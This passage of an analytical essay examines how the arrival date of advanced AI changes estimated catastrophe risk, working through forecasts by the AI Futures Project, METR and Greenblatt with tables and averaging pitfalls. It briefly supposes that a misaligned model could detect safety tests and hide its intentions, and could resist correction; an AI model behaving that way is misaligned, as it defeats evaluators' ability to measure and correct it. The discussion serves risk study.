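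For the doubling time, Kokotajlo partly deferred to the impressions of Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs to confirm their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer. They were based on programmers' speed-up, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do. But these methods differ only in how they set the capability the Automated Coder needs. All three use the same larger model to turn that capability into a date, so an error elsewhere in the model would affect them all.

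METR has since made a more direct measurement. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

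METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times its historical level. If AI caused only 40 percent of the acceleration, the figure would be about 1.4. Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, but they have much less evidence for checking the 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful.

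### Risk estimates for different amounts of time

Drawing a risk curve from expert opinion would require each expert's risk estimate for at least two arrival dates. The surveys that McAleese and Gan cite give one risk figure for each group of experts, regardless of arrival date. The closest substitutes are estimates that compare plans.

Greenblatt published the best-known set of risk estimates in 2025. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, his plans range from Plan D to Plan A. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. The cumulative hazard is therefore 88 percent lower under Plan A, at 0.07 instead of 0.60.

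Plan A adds time, effort and enforcement all at once, so these 38 percentage points can't be credited to time alone. The same essay argues that most of the best safety practices are basic and have been known from the start, but that companies don't adopt them under competitive pressure. If that is right, enforcement accounts for much of the difference, and a slowdown without it might achieve little. Two more estimates would separate the effects, one for a slowdown with ten safety-minded people per company and one for Plan A's effort at full speed. For example, if Greenblatt estimated the risk at 20 percent with full effort but no slowdown, adding the slowdown would lower it by a further 13 points.

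The AI Futures Project also calls its proposal Plan A. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the United States and China agree to about a decade of slower development. Under current conditions, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. If the two outcomes are treated as the same, his estimates imply a reduction of at least 35 percentage points over ten years, or 3.5 points a year. This figure also overstates the effect of time, since the plan would require AI companies to publish nearly all their research and would let other companies and countries catch up.

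METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) comes closer to the right kind of question. In this pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) considered what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. One question was whether progress would then speed up more than threefold. Asking participants to estimate the risk of catastrophe if AI reached this level by 2027, and again if it did so by 2037, would give two points on each person's curve. With 18 participants, such a survey would be more useful for learning why people disagree than for estimating the true risk.

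Even good answers to that question could mislead, because the arrival date is also evidence about what kind of AI has arrived. Suppose language models carry a 20 percent risk if they reach the milestone early and 15 percent if they reach it late, while brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects carries 60 and 55 percent. Suppose also that three quarters of early arrivals would be language models and three quarters of late ones would be brain-like. A forecaster who believed this should report a 30 percent risk for early arrival and 45 percent for late arrival. Readers of the survey would conclude that delay raises the risk, although delaying either kind of AI would lower its risk by five percentage points. Researchers therefore have to ask forecasters what would happen if the *same* kind of system arrived later.

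### Measuring the productivity of safety research

Estimates of how quickly safety research lowers risk differ widely, even within one organisation. Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's example gives a productivity of 0.086 a month. Kokotajlo's figures imply much less. If research alone lowers the cumulative hazard over ten years from the level that matches a 75 percent risk to the level that matches 15 percent, its productivity is about 0.018 a month. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the productivity is 0.012. Ten years at Gan's rate would reduce a 75 percent risk to less than 0.01 percent.

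The gap may come partly from the kinds of danger each figure covers, since the proposal also addresses the risk of a few people seizing power, which alignment research wouldn't prevent. Kokotajlo also doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without AI's help, while Gan's figure is for research done when AI can already automate software engineering. Still, applying Gan's rate to a long pause contradicts Kokotajlo's judgment about such a pause.

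The new measurements of research productivity are about capabilities. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, and P-Zero Research has tested how well AI systems judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. An evaluator with access like METR's could try something similar for safety by keeping one model's capabilities fixed, letting a safety team work on it for six months, and running the same secret tests before and after. If dangerous behaviour fell from 10 cases per 1,000 tasks to 2.5, the productivity for that kind of behaviour would be ln 4 / 6, or 0.23 a month. Repeating the tests on the next, stronger model would show how much of the improvement lasts, and comparing teams of different sizes would show how quickly the returns diminish.

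Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take years because a capable model with the wrong goals might notice the tests and hide its intentions until it no longer needs to. This is also a reason to distrust such a measurement. If half the hazard came from failures that neither the tests nor the research addressed, the true productivity in the example would be only 0.08 a month. Evaluators could partly check for this by training hidden flaws into some models and seeing whether the safety team finds them, although planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own.

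### A test that changes only the date

Until someone makes such measurements, a reader can still test how much a model's result depends on the arrival date. The following procedure works for any model that includes one.

1. Fix the milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six different things that a "timeline" might count down to, among them a system with given abilities, the point after which people can no longer change course, and everyone's death.
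2. Move the date by one year, and then by ten, without changing anything else. Ten years are necessary because a threshold or an S-curve can hide a large effect behind a small first step.
3. State which other inputs stay the same and which ones the modeller refits after the move. This includes whether developers change their speed.
4. Repeat the calculation with a different risk curve, and if possible with a different model.
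5. Report the change in percentage points per year, together with the dates it applies to.

The third step can determine the result. Suppose the takeoff in Gan's scenario begins a year earlier, so that safety researchers lose a year of work beforehand, and the laboratories keep the same speed. If that lost year would have been as productive as a year of takeoff, the risk rises from 75 to 98 percent. If the modeller instead refits the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the date has no effect. Refitting makes sense when comparing two policies in the same world, but it can't test whether the date matters, because it gives full speed the same risk whatever the date.

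The last column of the table shows how much catastrophe risk increases in several of the models when AI arrives one year earlier.

| Model and change | Risk before | Risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's line, arrival in 2029 instead of 2030 | 42% | 43% | 1 point |
| 0.5·e^(−0.05T), one year away instead of two | 45.2% | 47.6% | 2.3 points |
| Cook and Corlouer, medium difficulty, research only, one year away instead of two | 80.2% | 85.8% | 5.6 points |
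| Gan, lost year as productive as takeoff | 75% | 98% | 23 points |
| Gan, lost year a tenth as productive | 75% | 78.5% | 3.5 points |
| Gan, hazards refitted | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The differences come mostly from the assumed productivity of safety work. Gan's two held cases use the same equations and milestone, but the increase is 23 points in one and 3.5 in the other because they assume different values for one number that nobody knows. The shape of the curve makes little difference over a year or two.

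For some models, points per year are a poor summary of how much the arrival date matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's September game, moving the date by several years may change nothing, but moving it further may switch the firms from pausing to permanent racing. A modeller should report the date at which that switch happens instead of averaging over it.

### Averaging over uncertain dates

Nobody knows the arrival date, and putting the median or average date into a risk curve generally doesn't give the average risk. With the curve 0.5·e^(−0.05T), where T is the number of years until arrival, the risk is 30.3 percent if arrival is certain to come in ten years. If arrival is equally likely to come in two years or 18, the average is still ten years, but the average risk is 32.8 percent (45.2 percent at two years and 20.3 percent at 18). Uncertainty raises the risk here because the curve flattens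 as T grows, so losing eight years adds about 15 percentage points, while gaining eight removes only about 10.

On a curve that gets steeper, uncertainty about the arrival date instead lowers the average risk. Take an S-curve that starts at 99 percent, with the odds of catastrophe halving every five years. With exactly ten years to prepare, the risk is 96.1 percent. With an even chance of two or 18 years, it averages 93.9 percent. Someone who thinks the problem is very hard should therefore prefer an uncertain date to a certain one with the same average, because only a long wait lowers the risk much. On a straight line, uncertainty makes no difference to the average risk unless some of the possible dates fall after the line reaches zero.

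Real forecasts are much more lopsided than a coin flip. The August update gives each forecaster's dates for the Automated Coder at three percentiles. The last two columns are calculated from the same exponential curve, counting from mid-August 2026. The average weights the three dates at 30, 40 and 30 percent, a standard rough approximation.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Risk at the median date | Average risk |
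|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 47.0% | 46.0% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 42.1% | 32.9% |

The risks at Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates differ by only 5 percentage points. Their average risks differ by 13 points, mainly because Lifland left a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Neither Lifland's median date nor his average date gives his average risk, which is 33 percent. The curve gives a risk of 42 percent at his median date and 24 percent at his average date, which falls in mid-2041 with the same weights.

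The low average depends on each of those decades lowering the risk at the same rate. If AI took until 2070 because it needed a method nobody has discovered yet, much of the work done before the discovery might not apply, and Lifland's average would be closer to the risk at the median date.

### When time affects several risks at once

A similar mistake can happen when a model multiplies several probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that researchers fail to align the system and that governments fail to contain it. Each failure has an 80 percent chance if AI arrives soon and a 40 percent chance if it arrives late. If early and late arrival are equally likely, each failure has an average chance of 60 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 36 percent.

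Within each world the failures are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a risk of 64 percent in the short world and 16 percent in the long one. The true figure is the average of these, 40 percent. Multiplying the two failures' average probabilities understates the risk because lack of time causes both failures, so they tend to happen together.

The error grows with the number of steps. With six failures that follow the same pattern, multiplying the averages gives a risk of 4.7 percent, but the true average is 13.3 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of the danger from power-seeking AI has six steps, but it avoids this error in principle because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the example with two failures, someone who learned that alignment had failed should conclude that they are probably in the short world and raise their estimate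 of the chance that containment fails from 60 to 67 percent. The product is then the correct 40 percent. People who fill in such a model may not make that adjustment.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If more time makes alignment easier but lets dangerous hardware spread to more groups, the chance that alignment fails might fall from 80 to 40 percent while the chance that containment fails rises from 40 to 80 percent. The averages are still 60 percent and their product is still 36 percent, but the true risk is 32 percent whether AI arrives early or late, even though the arrival date strongly affects both steps.

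The safest method is to calculate the whole risk for each possible arrival date, then average the results. In a simulation, modellers can do this by drawing an arrival date at the start of each run and letting every other input depend on it.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published a large revision of its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that METR's findings were the biggest single reason for the revision. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

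This date is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and in August Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of that milestone arriving before 2029. His median for it has since moved at least a year earlier. Comparing the new date with his August median for the Automated Coder, which was already November 2027, would wrongly suggest that his forecast had not changed.

The other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to do all the programming an Automated Coder does, so it can't arrive first. A forecaster who expects it in 2027 must also expect the Automated Coder by the end of that year. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, so it has since moved at least two years earlier. Brendan Halstead's has moved at least one year earlier.

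The new forecasts still differ by method:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up gained per unit of capability | July or December 2027 |
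| Extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and warns against treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Every date from the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so an estimate of the actual risk has to account separately for the chance of a slowdown.

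If the expected date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moves from the end of 2028 to the end of September 2027, an exponential risk curve that starts at 50 percent at the end of 2026 gives a rise in risk from 45.2 to 48.2 percent, or 2.3 points for each year lost. A straight line, an S-curve and an exponential with a 20 percent floor, all with the same initial slope, give increases of 2.8 to 3.1 points in total. With McAleese's slope of one point a year, the increase is 1.25 points. Choosing between the February 2027 and mid-2028 methods changes the risk by 3.2 points, slightly more than the revision does.

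By that measure, even a large change in the forecast hardly matters. Kokotajlo evidently disagrees, since 凤凰网 reports that he reacted to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger. He may think the curve is much steeper, as it is in Gan's model when safety research is very productive. Or the reason may be that the extra time would have made a particular policy possible. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, which would be too late if AI took over AI research in 2027.

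The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and by his estimates the plan would lower the risk by at least 35 points. If an early arrival ruled out the deal, the overall risk would rise by roughly 2 to 7 points, or more if the risk without a deal is well above 50 percent. The increase could be smaller if the new forecast prompted governments to act sooner. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

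### Parameters and model structure

Critics of AI risk modelling often say that people argue at length about a model's inputs but rarely about its structure, meaning which events it includes and how they affect each other. If the structure leaves out something important, better inputs won't fix the model.

For example, suppose people expect powerful AI and a solution to the alignment problem to take ten years each on average, with either equally likely to come first. If AI comes first, it has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 50 percent times 40 percent, or 20 percent. This calculation assumes that a solution found after AI arrives comes too late to help. Now suppose that a catastrophe would happen an average of five years after AI arrives, and that a solution found in the meantime would prevent it. If all the waiting times follow the constant-hazard formula,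 a third of the catastrophes are prevented, and the risk falls to 13.3 percent with the original inputs unchanged.

The arrival date also matters less in the new version. Doubling the average time until AI arrives lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points in the simple model and by 4.4 in the new version. Which version is right depends on whether people could still apply a solution after a misaligned system was in use, and estimating the original three numbers more carefully would not settle that. If such a system would resist correction, the simple model is better.

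The result can also depend on whether a model lists the steps required for catastrophe or the steps required for survival. If catastrophe requires six failures, each with an independent 60 percent chance, the risk is 4.7 percent. If survival instead requires six successes, each with the same independent chance, the risk is 95.3 percent. People who are unsure often give probabilities near the middle, so whoever lists the steps may influence the result more than the people who estimate the probabilities.

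When the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, its expected date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, a smaller change. On the exponential curve, delaying an arrival that is two years away by three to five years lowers the risk by 6 to 10 points.

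If METR is right, the model underestimated how much AI would speed up progress before full automation. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues considered whether different inputs or changes to the model could explain the discrepancy, but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecasters had tried to allow for such errors. In August, Lifland set his dates later than the model's in case it contained unknown mistakes, as he had successfully done with an earlier version. Halstead cut the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly for the same reason. Three months later, the new evidence pointed towards earlier dates. Allowing for unknown errors should probably widen a forecast at both ends, unless there is a specific reason to expect the errors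 to lie in one direction.

More elaborate models only partly solve the problem, because every new event needs its own inputs, and an author who has many possible structures to choose from can pick one that gives a welcome result. In August, for instance, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to retrain a model before a new method takes effect, which slowed its predicted takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that its authors may have missed similar steps. It would help if modellers chose at least two different structures before seeing any results, then published the result of the date test for each.
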